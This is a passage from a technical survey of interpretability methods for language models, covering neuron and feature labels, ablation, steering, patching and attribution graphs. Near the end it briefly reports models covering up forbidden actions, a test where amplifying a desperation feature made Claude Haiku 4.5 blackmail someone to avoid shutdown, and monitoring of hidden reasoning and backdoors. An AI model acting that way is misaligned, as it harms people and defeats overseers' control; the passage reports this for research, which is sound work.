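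The tests covered over 12,000 neurons and autoencoder features from GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Labels written from example texts did better on the input test and usually worse on the output test, often by large margins of up to 15% to 30%. Labels that drew on all three sources beat those from any one method on both tests. The one exception was a set of Llama neuron labels that other researchers had already selected by simulation score, which scored higher on the input test. Labels from vocabulary projection improved with layer depth.

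The output test is fairly easy to pass, because the judge only has to prefer the label to two random alternatives. It also uses higher activations than the unit may ever reach on its own, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it fairly noisy. But both kinds of label are judged by the same test, so the noise does not explain why one does better.

One feature studied by Gur-Arieh and colleagues fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and it promotes tokens related to war. A good label needs both facts, because the feature promotes "war" where the text is likely to continue with "trade war" or "bidding war". To see how often input and output labels differ, the researchers compared them for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels matched in 41% of cases. In 23% the output label was a broader version of the input label, in another 23% the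 two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

The output lists also helped find inputs that activate features. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma 2 autoencoders are "dead", meaning that nobody has found a text that activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output lists of such features and activated 62% of those in the residual stream, but only 9% of those in MLP layers. In 73% of the successes, the prompt was the marker that opens every text, followed by a single token from a list.

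### Features that write what they read

If output lists can predict inputs this well, some features must write the very tokens they fire on. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often this goes together with an effect on the output. They start from the 20 tokens at the top of a feature's vocabulary projection. The *input score* is the share of the feature's strongest firings that fall on one of those 20. For the *output score*, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and find the most likely of the 20 as the next token. If its probability is p and its rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

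(1 − r/V) × p

and subtract the same quantity without amplification. V is so large that the bracket is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is nearly the probability that amplification gives to one of the listed tokens.

They scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and in between both were low. Most features scored high on one measure or on neither. Arad and colleagues found a few that scored high on both, but give no percentage. These are three of their examples:

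| Layer | Top tokens | Input score | Output score | Text under amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | forms of "primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | "school" again and again |
| 22 | forms of "hair" | 0 | 0.81 | a fluent sentence about a girl's hair |
| 18 | forms of "contact" | 0.87 | 0.22 | "lenses" again and again |

The "primary" feature shows how vocabulary projection can mislead. Later layers use its vector to predict the word that comes after "primary", though a reader would expect from its clear list that the feature makes the model write "primary" itself. The "contact" feature behaves much the same way, and its output score is fairly high only because "lenses" is also on its list, some way below the top. So even some of the few features with two high scores don't promote the word they detect.

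The rarity of these features shows that what a feature fires on is usually a poor guide to the tokens it promotes. A feature with a low input score can still have a clear role in both its input and its output, since the score is high only if the feature fires on the tokens in its own output list. The "war" feature would probably score low, as would the "John" neuron if someone scored it this way, although both have describable inputs and outputs. Few words directly follow themselves, so a unit that fires on a word and immediately predicts the same word would rarely help a model.

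The distinction is useful for steering. Arad and colleagues filtered out autoencoder features with low output scores, and got scores on a benchmark called AxBench two to three times the published ones for autoencoder features. The filter accounts for only part of that gain, because their own run without it already beat the published scores. Compared with that run, the filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in the other. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly found that choosing features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to steer towards it.

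### Both sides from the weights

Liu and Deng go further and describe features from weights alone, using texts only to check the result. They project a feature's two vectors onto four parts of the model, two of which belong to attention. An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector at every position. The score between two positions is the dot product of one position's query with an earlier position's key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The head turns these scores into shares that sum to one and copies information from the earlier positions in those proportions.

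| Vector | Projected onto | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Token embeddings | Which input tokens tend to make the feature fire |
| Decoder | Token unembeddings | Which next tokens it raises |
| Decoder | Queries of a head in the next layer | How it changes which earlier positions the head copies from |
| Decoder | Keys of a head in the next layer | How it changes how much later positions copy from this one |

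On the input side, the first projection covers only single tokens. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) partly extends it to neurons that respond to the surrounding text. Some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small spread their attention widely and depend little on content, so their combined output is close to a simple weighted sum over the preceding text. Using one sample text to set the scale, Gibson could identify hundreds of these neurons in the first layer from the weights.

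Liu and Deng call a feature *semantic* if its list of tokens is coherent by three measures. The top ten tokens must be similar in spelling, their embeddings must point in similar directions, and the scores of the top 100 must be concentrated on a few tokens. One feature that passes, in layer 27 of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, has "freezer", "ice" and "chilled" near the top of its list. With the decoder projection, an average of 24.0% of features per layer passed in the 2-billion-parameter model and 25.6% in the 9-billion-parameter one.

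The figure of a quarter depends partly on the cutoffs. None of the three measures has a natural threshold, so Liu and Deng set each at the median for the layer two-thirds of the way through the model. About 50% of features pass with looser cutoffs and about 10% with stricter ones, but the pattern over depth holds steady. Requiring similar spelling also counts against a feature that raises "iron", "gold" and "mercury", which most people would call coherent. When Llama-3-70B was given only a feature's top five tokens and asked whether they had one meaning, its answers matched the classification about nine times in ten. But this test covered only features that had passed all three measures or failed all three, not the borderline cases.

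In Gemma 2 the pass rate is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B the pass rate for the decoder projection is almost zero in the first layers and over 50% in the last, while the rate for the encoder projection starts very high and becomes negligible after the first third. This is probably because Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, while Llama has two. In Gemma 2, a feature that detects "primary" and writes along that word's embedding automatically gets "primary" at the top of its output list. In Llama the two lists differ, and the early features detect input tokens. A clear output list from an early layer of Gemma 2 may therefore reflect the input.

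### Checking the predictions by ablation

To test whether the lists predict real effects, Liu and Deng took up to 100 semantic features per layer and ran the model on each one's strongest example. They set the feature to zero and recorded how far the logit of its top token moved. For comparison, they did the same with a feature from the same layer that had failed all three measures, had a decoder vector of nearly the same length and was active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on model and layer. The comparison feature's median effect was at most 0.13 logits, while the semantic feature's ranged from 0.8 to 7.1, and a fall of 0.8 cuts a token's odds by more than half.

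This is good evidence that the lists mean something, but the comparison is biased in their favor. A feature adds its decoder vector times its activation to the stream, and the pairs match only in the vector. The semantic feature is tested on the example where it is most active, while its partner only has to be active there, so some of the gap may come from the difference in activation. The measure also ignores direction, so it counts a feature as a success whether it raises or lowers its top token. A stricter version would match the activations and check the sign.

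Liu and Deng also used the attention projections to simulate how much attention each feature, acting as a query, would give to every other feature acting as a key. They found two other kinds of feature. The first, a *query specialist*, gives more than 95% of its attention to just ten keys in some head. By this standard, 54% of features in the larger Gemma 2 model were specialists, but only 10% in Llama. These shares are hard to interpret because the simulation includes all 16,000 or 32,000 features at once, whereas only a few hundred might be active on a real input. The second kind, a *key hub*, is rarer and receives attention from many queries.

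Ablation results again matched the predictions. Removing a query specialist typically changed the head's attention about 100 times as much as removing a matched feature did. Removing a key hub had 9 to 37 times the effect of removing its partner, but the effect was tiny. Attention from later positions to the hub's position changed by less than a third of a percentage point on average. In Gemma 2, features that fail the test for coherent tokens tend to play a larger role in attention than those that pass, so an unreadable list of tokens is not evidence that a feature does nothing.

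### Roles that no topic label could express

A feature that redirects attention has a role, but a topic such as "chemistry" or "freezers" would be the wrong kind of description for it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an older example, neurons that regulate confidence.

One type, known as entropy neurons, acts through the rescaling before the unembedding, which divides the stream by its overall size. Suppose the stream has length 3, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the logits. By Pythagoras, the new length is 5, so the rescaling shrinks everything else to three-fifths of its former size, including the differences between logits. If two tokens were competing with a gap of 3 logits, the gap falls to 1.8, and the probability of the leading token drops from 95%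 to 86%. The neuron has lowered the model's confidence in its answer without changing the order of the tokens.

Vocabulary projection gives such a neuron scores near zero for every token, so it looks as if it does nothing. The J-lens also misses this effect, because its matrix stops at the final stream, just before the rescaling through which the neuron acts. A firing pattern could also mislead. If the neuron happened to fire mostly on chemistry, where the model is often overconfident, the label "chemistry" would predict its activations well but wouldn't describe its effect on confidence.

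The other type shifts each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. Suppose "the" is 1,000 times as common as "sodium", and the neuron adds 0.1 times the natural log of each token's frequency. The gap between their logits then grows by 0.1 × ln 1,000, or about 0.69, which roughly doubles the odds of "the" against "sodium". This moves the prediction towards what one would guess without reading the text. The neuron's output list would have common words at one end and rare ones at the other, and an explainer might well call it a neuron for function words.

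### Writing is not being read

The unembedding multiplies the whole stream, so it always reads what a unit writes directly to the output. Any other route to the output depends on whether later layers read the write. Liu and Deng's attention projections cover only the next layer, so they would miss a feature whose vector matters only to a head five layers later. Autoencoder features raise a further difficulty, because the "write" that an ablation removes is a piece of the stream that the researcher has marked out, and neurons or heads in several earlier layers may have put it there.

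To find later neurons that could respond to a unit, one can take the dot product of the unit's output vector with their input vectors. A large product shows that a later neuron could respond, but whether it does depends on the rest of the stream. Suppose the chemistry neuron has an activation of 3, and its output vector has a dot product of 0.4 with the gate vector of a later neuron. It then adds 1.2 to that neuron's gate. If everything else in the stream brings the gate to 0, the value after SiLU goes from 0 to 0.92, and the later neuron can act. If everything else brings it to −6, the value goes from −0.01 to −0.04, and almost nothing gets through. The weights are the same in both cases, so one has to run the model to learn which occurs. If chemistry passages always produce the second, the later neuron never uses the chemistry neuron's output. Tigges and colleagues therefore sort a neuron's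 firings by the circuits it takes part in, and Shone and Dunlap test neurons as detectors and for steering.

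## Evidence from switching units off and turning them up

Running the model shows whether later neurons respond to what a unit writes. To find out whether their response matters, researchers change the unit's activation in the middle of a run and compare the output with that of a normal run. They have three main ways of doing this:

| Method | What the researcher does | What a change in the output suggests |
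|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Sets the unit's activation to zero or to an average value | The model needs the unit for this output (necessity) |
| Steering | Raises the activation, or adds the unit's output vector to the stream | A push from the unit is enough to change the output (sufficiency) |
| Activation patching | Replaces the activation with its value from a run on another input | The unit carries some of the difference between the two inputs (mediation) |

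The interchange interventions of causal abstraction are activation patching with an algorithm to predict the result.

This example uses the neuron that adds 0.5 to the logits of element names per unit of activation, and it ignores later layers. On a prompt about chemistry, the neuron's activation is 3 and the logit of "sodium" is 4. On a similar prompt about cooking, its activation is 0 and the logit is 1. Ablating the neuron on the chemistry prompt lowers the logit from 4 to 2.5. Steering it to an activation of 9 on the cooking prompt raises the logit from 1 to 5.5. Patching the activation of 3 from the chemistry prompt into the cooking prompt raises the logit from 1 to 2.5, so the neuron accounts for half of the difference in the logit between the prompts and other units account for the rest.

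The three methods can give different results. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every input, and later layers depend on it. Setting the activation to zero does a lot of damage, but patching in the activation from another prompt changes nothing, because that activation is also 3. No label that names a subject could be right for this neuron, even though removing it harms the model. Steering can also change the output on prompts where a neuron never fires and so plays no part in the model's normal processing.

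### Selective units and important units

Researchers compared firing patterns with the effects of ablation in image classifiers well before they did so in large language models. Many units in these networks respond mainly to one class of image, such as beds, and it is natural to assume that the network relies on them to recognise that class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this assumption. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

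(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and r is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 6 on beds and 2 on everything else scores 0.5, and one that responds only to beds scores 1.

Morcos and colleagues then set each unit to zero and recorded how much worse the network did on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, selective units were no more important than others. The selectivity index gives a low score to a unit that has a little information about every class, but a measure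 that counts this information gave similar results. They chose zero as the replacement value after finding that setting units to their average did more damage, so the size of the effect depends partly on the replacement value.

The effect of switching units off also depends on the network. A network trained on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than one trained on the correct labels as more units were switched off.

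*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit barely changes average accuracy, but found that it often greatly reduces accuracy on a few classes. Without a unit that responds to beds, for example, the network was much worse at recognising classes related to beds. The average can easily hide such losses. In a network with 100 classes, if removing a unit lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by only half a point. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, add that gains on other classes could make up for the loss, and that the class that suffered was not always the one the unit was selective for.

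In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe mixed evidence from other studies. Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed units one at a time, but removing many together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. In work on language, Dalvi and colleagues did more damage by ablating units selective for linguistic features than by ablating less selective ones. Donnelly and Roegiest ablated a well-known "sentiment neuron", with equivocal effects.

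Leavitt and Morcos thought that the reliance on ablation might explain these conflicts. Removing a unit from a finished network shows only how that network, which learned to work with the unit in place, copes without it. It can't show whether the network had to learn a selective unit in the first place. So they changed what networks learn, by training them to minimise

classification loss − α × average selectivity.

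A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive one rewards it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of 2.5 had no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by about 2%. In a larger network trained on Tiny ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity, even slightly, made every network perform worse. The selectivity does not seem to have merely moved from single units to combinations of units, because the most selective combinations that a search could find had also become less selective.

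This is strong evidence that an image classifier can do without class-selective units in its middle layers. It is much weaker evidence about units with labels like "fur" or "curve". A unit that detects fur fires on many kinds of animal and so scores low on class selectivity, but it has a clear label and may be important. Morcos and colleagues note that they did not examine selectivity for such features. Leavitt and Morcos mention work by Ukita in which ablating units selective for edge orientation did more damage than ablating others. The retraining experiment shows that a network could have learned to manage without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has.

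### GPT-4's labels under intervention

A selectivity index is a crude substitute for a label. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested written labels that GPT-4 had produced for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each into a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text on which each neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted its label.

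On average, 64% of the strings that fitted a label activated the neuron, and 50% of the strings that activated the neuron fitted the label. The harmonic mean of these two shares, averaged over the neurons, was 0.56, while labels paired with random neurons scored zero. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Among these neurons, a higher simulation score did not go with a better result (the correlation was −0.1).

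For the intervention test, the researchers gave the model prompts it could always complete correctly, such as "The year after 2023 is". They replaced a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation when the prompt said 2000 instead of 2023. If the neuron carried the year, the model should now answer 2001. They ran two tasks for each of several common concepts, because one neuron labelled "numerical values" might detect a number while another with the same label might compare two numbers.

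The researchers swapped groups of neurons, starting with those whose labels GPT-4 was most confident about. On most tasks, these groups changed the model's answers no more often than random groups of the same size. Groups chosen by labels about numbers did better than random, but still far worse than groups chosen by a third method, which ignored the labels and picked the neurons whose activations correlated best with the target words in the test prompts. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. They found no single neuron whose activation alone changed the model's answer.

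The success of the correlation method matters as much as the failure of the labels. Like the labels, the method relied on firing patterns, so these patterns can help locate neurons that have an effect if we measure them accurately on the task in question. But the method located a group of hundreds of neurons that jointly represent a year, and we learn little about what any one neuron contributes from knowing that it belongs to the group.

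A single neuron can also fail this test even when the model relies on it. A neuron that only detects the presence of a year has much the same activation for 2000 and 2023, so exchanging the two values changes nothing. Swapping in the activation from a word that is not a year, which the method allows, could reveal the neuron's role. A failure to change 2024 into 2001 is therefore evidence against the claim that the neuron carries the specific year, but weaker evidence against the looser claim that it helps the model handle years.

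### Features that detect a state without controlling it

A feature can be good at detecting something about the model's own state and still be useless for changing that state. Ferrando and colleagues reported in 2024 that some autoencoder features in Gemma 2 distinguish entities the model can recall facts about from those it can't. This raised the hope that the model could be better calibrated, answering the questions it can answer correctly and declining the rest.

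Vicentino (2026), in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, looked for the same kind of feature in Qwen3.6-27B. The best feature separated known from unknown entities with a score of 0.814, where guessing scores 0.5. A linear classifier trained on the model's activations scored 0.887, which was not a statistically clear improvement. But steering with the feature had no effect on when the model declined to answer.

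Vicentino then ablated 200 features together, 0.3% of the autoencoder's dictionary. The effect differed from that of ablating 200 random features by 4 to 8 standard deviations. This showed that the features had some special effect, but identifying it required reading the answers. Without that check, a researcher might have concluded that the features control calibration. Vicentino had Claude check the answers and found that, on known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to none. The fall means less than the rise, because the model got so few right to begin with. Ablating the features had made the model more willing to invent answers, including about things it was supposed to know.

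A feature can also track a number that the model has to act on without controlling the model's behaviour. In an informal experiment, a developer fine-tuned a version of Gemma 4 to express personality traits according to scores in its system prompt, such as 0.94 for neuroticism. Some autoencoder features tracked the score with correlations of around 0.9 and seemed to control the traits, but steering them changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. Steering a direction built from the contrast between anxious and calm text did change it, and the 32 features that contributed most to that direction included none of those that tracked the score. Those features probably just detected the number in the prompt. Detection and control overlapped more for refusal, where 13 of the 32 features that best detected harmful prompts were also among the 32 most closely aligned with a direction that controls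 whether the model refuses.

Features can differ in this way even when they fire on similar inputs and promote similar tokens. In the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary results on two such features. Both fire on the word "green" and in similar contexts, both promote tokens related to green, and both are active when someone asks the model for the colour of grass in one word. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the second changes nothing. The second feature is connected to later features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00, the code for green, to 0000FF, the code for blue. If they had tested only the question about grass, they might have concluded that the model didn't use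 the second feature.

They collected ten groups of three to five such look-alikes. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given prompt, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely they were to be that one. A score of 0 means that the right feature always came first, and random ordering averages 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when given only the features' strongest examples, and 0.446 when also given the tokens that each feature promotes. Adding the later features that each one connects to brought the score to 0.355, which is still far from reliable.

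### Why switching a unit off can have no effect

The hex-code feature had no effect on the first prompt because the prompt didn't require it. Ablation can also show no effect on prompts where the model does use the unit.

One reason is redundancy. Suppose that three neurons each add 1 along the same direction d on chemistry passages, and later layers respond fully to any total of 2 or more. Removing any one of the three leaves a total of 2 and changes nothing. A researcher who tested each neuron separately would decide that none of them matters, although removing all three would abolish the response. One can avoid this mistake by removing the shared direction from the stream instead of removing a single neuron. If d has length one, this means replacing the stream x with

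x − (x·d)d,

which takes out what every unit has written along d. The drawback is that anything else that overlaps with d goes too, so the operation can remove more than the concept of interest.

Training can encourage such copies. Dropout switches off a random share of the units at every training step. Morcos and colleagues trained small networks with shares of 10%, 20% and 30%, and could then remove up to the same share of units with very little loss of accuracy. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels did much worse beyond that point. They suggest that such a network can store the same information in just enough places for it to survive the dropout.

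*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units in each MLP layer compute either A × B or A × (1 − B), where A and B are numbers between 0 and 1. These units can therefore stand for "A and B" or "A but not B". A few were readable without further analysis. Each of these few units was redundant on its own, but the model did use the features they tracked.

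Redundancy may also be why Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to break a fact. Researchers can account for some of this redundancy by ablating many units at once. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Because they ablated these activations together, the small effect can't be due to weak activations compensating for one another, though strong ones may have compensated for them.

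Another reason is self-repair, where other parts of the network change what they do in response to the ablation. Redundant copies are already active before the ablation, whereas in self-repair a component that was contributing little becomes active, or one that was working against the unit stops. *Interpretability in the Wild*, a 2022 study of how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right one of two names, gives a well-known example. Certain attention heads copy the name into the prediction. When the researchers switched these heads off, backup heads took over much of the copying, so the model did far better than expected from the size of the original heads' contribution.

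Some self-repair happens without any backup, because the rescaling before the unembedding can produce it. Suppose a unit writes a vector of length 3 at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has length 4, so the total length is 5. The unit contributes 0.5 logits to the lead of "sodium" over "potassium", and the rest of the stream contributes 2, for a total of 2.5. Removing the unit reduces the stream's length from 5 to 4, so the rescaling multiplies the remaining contribution by 5/4, and the lead is again 2 × 5/4 = 2.5 logits. Ablating the unit would therefore not change the lead, although the unit supplied a fifth of it.

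A researcher can detect self-repair by comparing how much a unit directly adds to a logit in a normal run with how much the logit falls after the ablation. Holding the outputs of later layers and the rescaling factor at their original values prevents the repair. Because of redundancy and self-repair, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that a unit has no role. A clear effect in the predicted place, like the one Liu and Deng found when they removed features with readable token lists, is much harder to explain away.

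### Why a push can have effects that the unit never has

Steering and patching can mislead in the opposite way, by producing an effect that doesn't occur when the model runs normally. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 that this can happen when researchers patch a direction instead of a whole set of neurons. Two hypothetical neurons illustrate their argument. Neuron A has an activation of 1 on chemistry passages and 0 on others, but no later layer uses its output. Neuron B is at 0 on every passage, but later layers would raise the logit of "sodium" if it fired. So neither neuron affects how the model handles chemistry.

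The direction halfway between them is v = (1, 1)/√2. The activations of A and B are (1, 0) on a chemistry passage and (0, 0) on a cooking passage, so their components along v are 1/√2 and 0. Patching the chemistry component into the run on the cooking passage adds v/√2, or (0.5, 0.5), to the activations. This sets B to 0.5, a value it never has on real text, and raises the logit of "sodium". The direction gets its information about chemistry from A and its effect on the output from B, so it seems to carry that information to the output. Makelov and colleagues call B's route to the output a dormant pathway. Patching both neurons in full would expose the problem here, because it would set them to (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged.

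They found directions of this kind in real language models, including one for the same task of choosing between two names. This is a problem for methods that search for a direction by training it to produce the expected change, because the search can find a dormant pathway as easily as one the model actually uses.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad, showing that it can also cover explanations most people would find natural and desirable. They also argued that the illusions in the experiments arose from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups disagree about whether a direction is discredited if it can be split into a part that later layers ignore and a part that is normally quiet, though nobody disputes the arithmetic of the two-neuron case. Rejecting every such direction seems too harsh, because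 when many neurons carry a concept together, later layers may ignore some of their output. But a patch is poor evidence of how the model processes ordinary text if it works only by driving later neurons to values they never reach on such text.

Steering takes this further because people often push much harder than any real input would, and the results can be strange. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt trained a single vector and four strengths so that adding the vector at each strength steers a language model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, and not towards the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third one.

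Adding more of a direction doesn't always give more of the same concept, because neurons in later layers can have different thresholds. Many researchers assume that it does, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Let s be the strength at which a direction is added. Suppose one later neuron starts to fire when s passes 1 and favours formal language by s − 1. Another starts when s passes 3, and it reduces the push towards formal language by 3(s − 3) while also favouring French. At a strength of 2, the model becomes more formal. At 4, the two effects on formality cancel (3 − 3 = 0), and only the push towards French remains. A researcher who tested only one of these strengths would confidently label the vector as either formal language or French, and either label would be wrong.

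Hewitt responds to the objection that these vectors are unnatural because training searched for exactly this behaviour. Hewitt argues that the usual alternatives, such as an autoencoder's directions or the difference between two average activations, are no more natural, and that vectors trained for steering work better. Hewitt adds that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it and show that the definition excludes these cases, but grants that some directions may behave linearly.

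The experiments prove that such vectors exist, but not that neurons or features commonly behave this way. The activations a neuron reaches on real text set a natural range of strengths for its output vector, and a steering result within that range is better evidence about the neuron than one far outside it. Galichin and colleagues got their gains by amplifying reasoning features beyond their natural range.

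### What practical use requires

For many purposes, a unit's normal role does not matter. A detector only needs a firing pattern that stays reliable on new text, and a steering vector only needs to have the desired effect with few side effects.

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons from open-weight models for both detection and steering. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons using their strongest examples, their automatic descriptions and the tokens that the J-lens gave for their output vectors. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. Neurons may compare less well at detection because harmful text comes in many forms, which a trained classifier can cover by drawing on many neurons, while steering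 needs only one direction that later layers already respond to. A practical advantage of neurons is that they can be used without training a dictionary or labelling data.

Shone and Dunlap audited a fine-tuned model by comparing each neuron with the same neuron in the original. They used the differences to find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into the model, such as backdoors. They also applied this comparison to "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that stops giving the right answers is as easy to misread as an ablation that has no effect, because the information may still be there.

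Results like these support a wider argument that interpretability can be useful long before it is complete. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) explains why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, prefers those where interpretability has a comparative advantage, and measures progress by results. Their motivating example is Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce evaluation awareness, the tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Such steering requires a direction with the right effect on behaviour, but not a complete list of the units that produce that effect.

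Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to monitor it. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of what the team wants to monitor happens only in the activations. Another reason is that models have exploited real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and people need to find out why.

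A partial understanding is enough for these purposes only if someone tests it on the task it will be used for. Vicentino's 200 features passed a statistical test but would still have made a model less truthful. Hewitt likewise recommends relying on strong evaluations rather than intuitions about what a direction means. Goel, Kauvar and Turner tested several features related to desperation in a fictional scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Amplifying one feature made it blackmail the person, while amplifying the others, which had looked much the same, did not. A monitor built on the wrong feature might have fired whenever the text merely discussed desperation.

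Investigating an incident is harder than monitoring or steering. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in the context drove its decision. If a desperation feature fired just before the model acted, the information was present, but to show that the model acted on it, an investigator would have to change the feature's activation in that same run, at a realistic strength, and follow the effect through the later layers to the action.

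## Evidence from the circuit around a unit

Tracing one feature's effect through the later layers is slow, and a model may use thousands of units to produce a single word. An *attribution graph* estimates all of these effects together for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the most likely next tokens, and the units in between that contributed noticeably to the output. Each connection has a number that estimates how much one node contributed to another. For any unit in the graph, a researcher can look up which earlier units made it fire on this prompt and which later units its output affected.

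### Estimating influence

Ablating every unit in turn would take one run of the model per unit. Gradients are much cheaper. The gradient of a logit with respect to a unit's activation is the rate at which the logit would change if the activation changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives this rate for every unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, multiply it by the activation:

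attribution = activation × change in the target per unit of activation.

The chemistry neuron that adds 0.5 to the logit of "sodium" per unit of activation gets an attribution of 1.5 when its activation is 3. Arora and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits as the target and keep the neurons whose attribution exceeds 0.5% of that sum. A neuron that raises one of the five logits and lowers another by the same amount therefore has an attribution of zero and drops out of the graph, although it may determine which token has the highest logit.

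The functions inside a network are nonlinear, so the raw gradient can be misleading. Arora and colleagues therefore treat SiLU as multiplication by a constant, which is its output divided by its input on the given prompt. For example, a gated neuron with a dot product of 2 on the gate side and 3 on the other has an activation of 5.28. SiLU turns the 2 into 1.76, so the constant is 0.88, and the activation is 0.88 × 2 × 3. Gradients would credit the full 5.28 to each dot product, counting it twice. Halving the gradients gives each dot product 2.64. An earlier neuron that supplied 1.5 of the 2 gets three-quarters of 2.64, or 1.98.

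Removing that earlier neuron would have a much larger effect. The gate's dot product would fall from 2 to 0.5, and the activation would fall by 4.35, from 5.28 to 0.93. Attribution divides credit for what happened on one prompt, which can differ a lot from what would happen if a unit were missing. Researchers therefore have to check the important parts of a graph by intervention. The method also treats each head's attention pattern as fixed, because it doesn't pass gradients through queries and keys. A unit that redirects attention, like the query specialists that Liu and Deng found, could have a large effect and still be missing from the graph.

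### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known graph of this kind comes from Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing, in the papers *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. It could use a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or it could work out the state first. According to Arora and colleagues' summary, the graphs showed that the model recalls the state, then its capital. Features for Dallas drive features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to drive features that promote "Austin". Anthropic's researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

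The word "Texas" doesn't appear in the question. A label based on firing patterns would correctly identify the active feature as one for Texas. The graph also shows that this feature is an intermediate step toward the answer. In a passage about Texan cooking, the same feature might be just as active but contribute nothing to naming a capital, because the units involved in finding a capital would be inactive.

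Anthropic traced learned features partly because many researchers thought neurons were too tangled to trace. In November 2025, Arora and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits through them. On the Dallas question, they found steps in the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct very similar to those Anthropic had found in learned features. This result is evidence against the view that circuits become readable only after dictionary learning.

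### Describing inputs and outputs separately

People still had to read these graphs by hand. They usually labelled each unit from the examples that activate it most strongly and from the tokens that vocabulary projection shows it promotes, both of which describe only the position where the unit fires. *ADAG* replaces this evidence with two lists for each unit on each prompt. The *input attribution* divides the unit's activation among the prompt's tokens, and the *output contribution* gives how much the unit adds to each likely next token, including at later positions.

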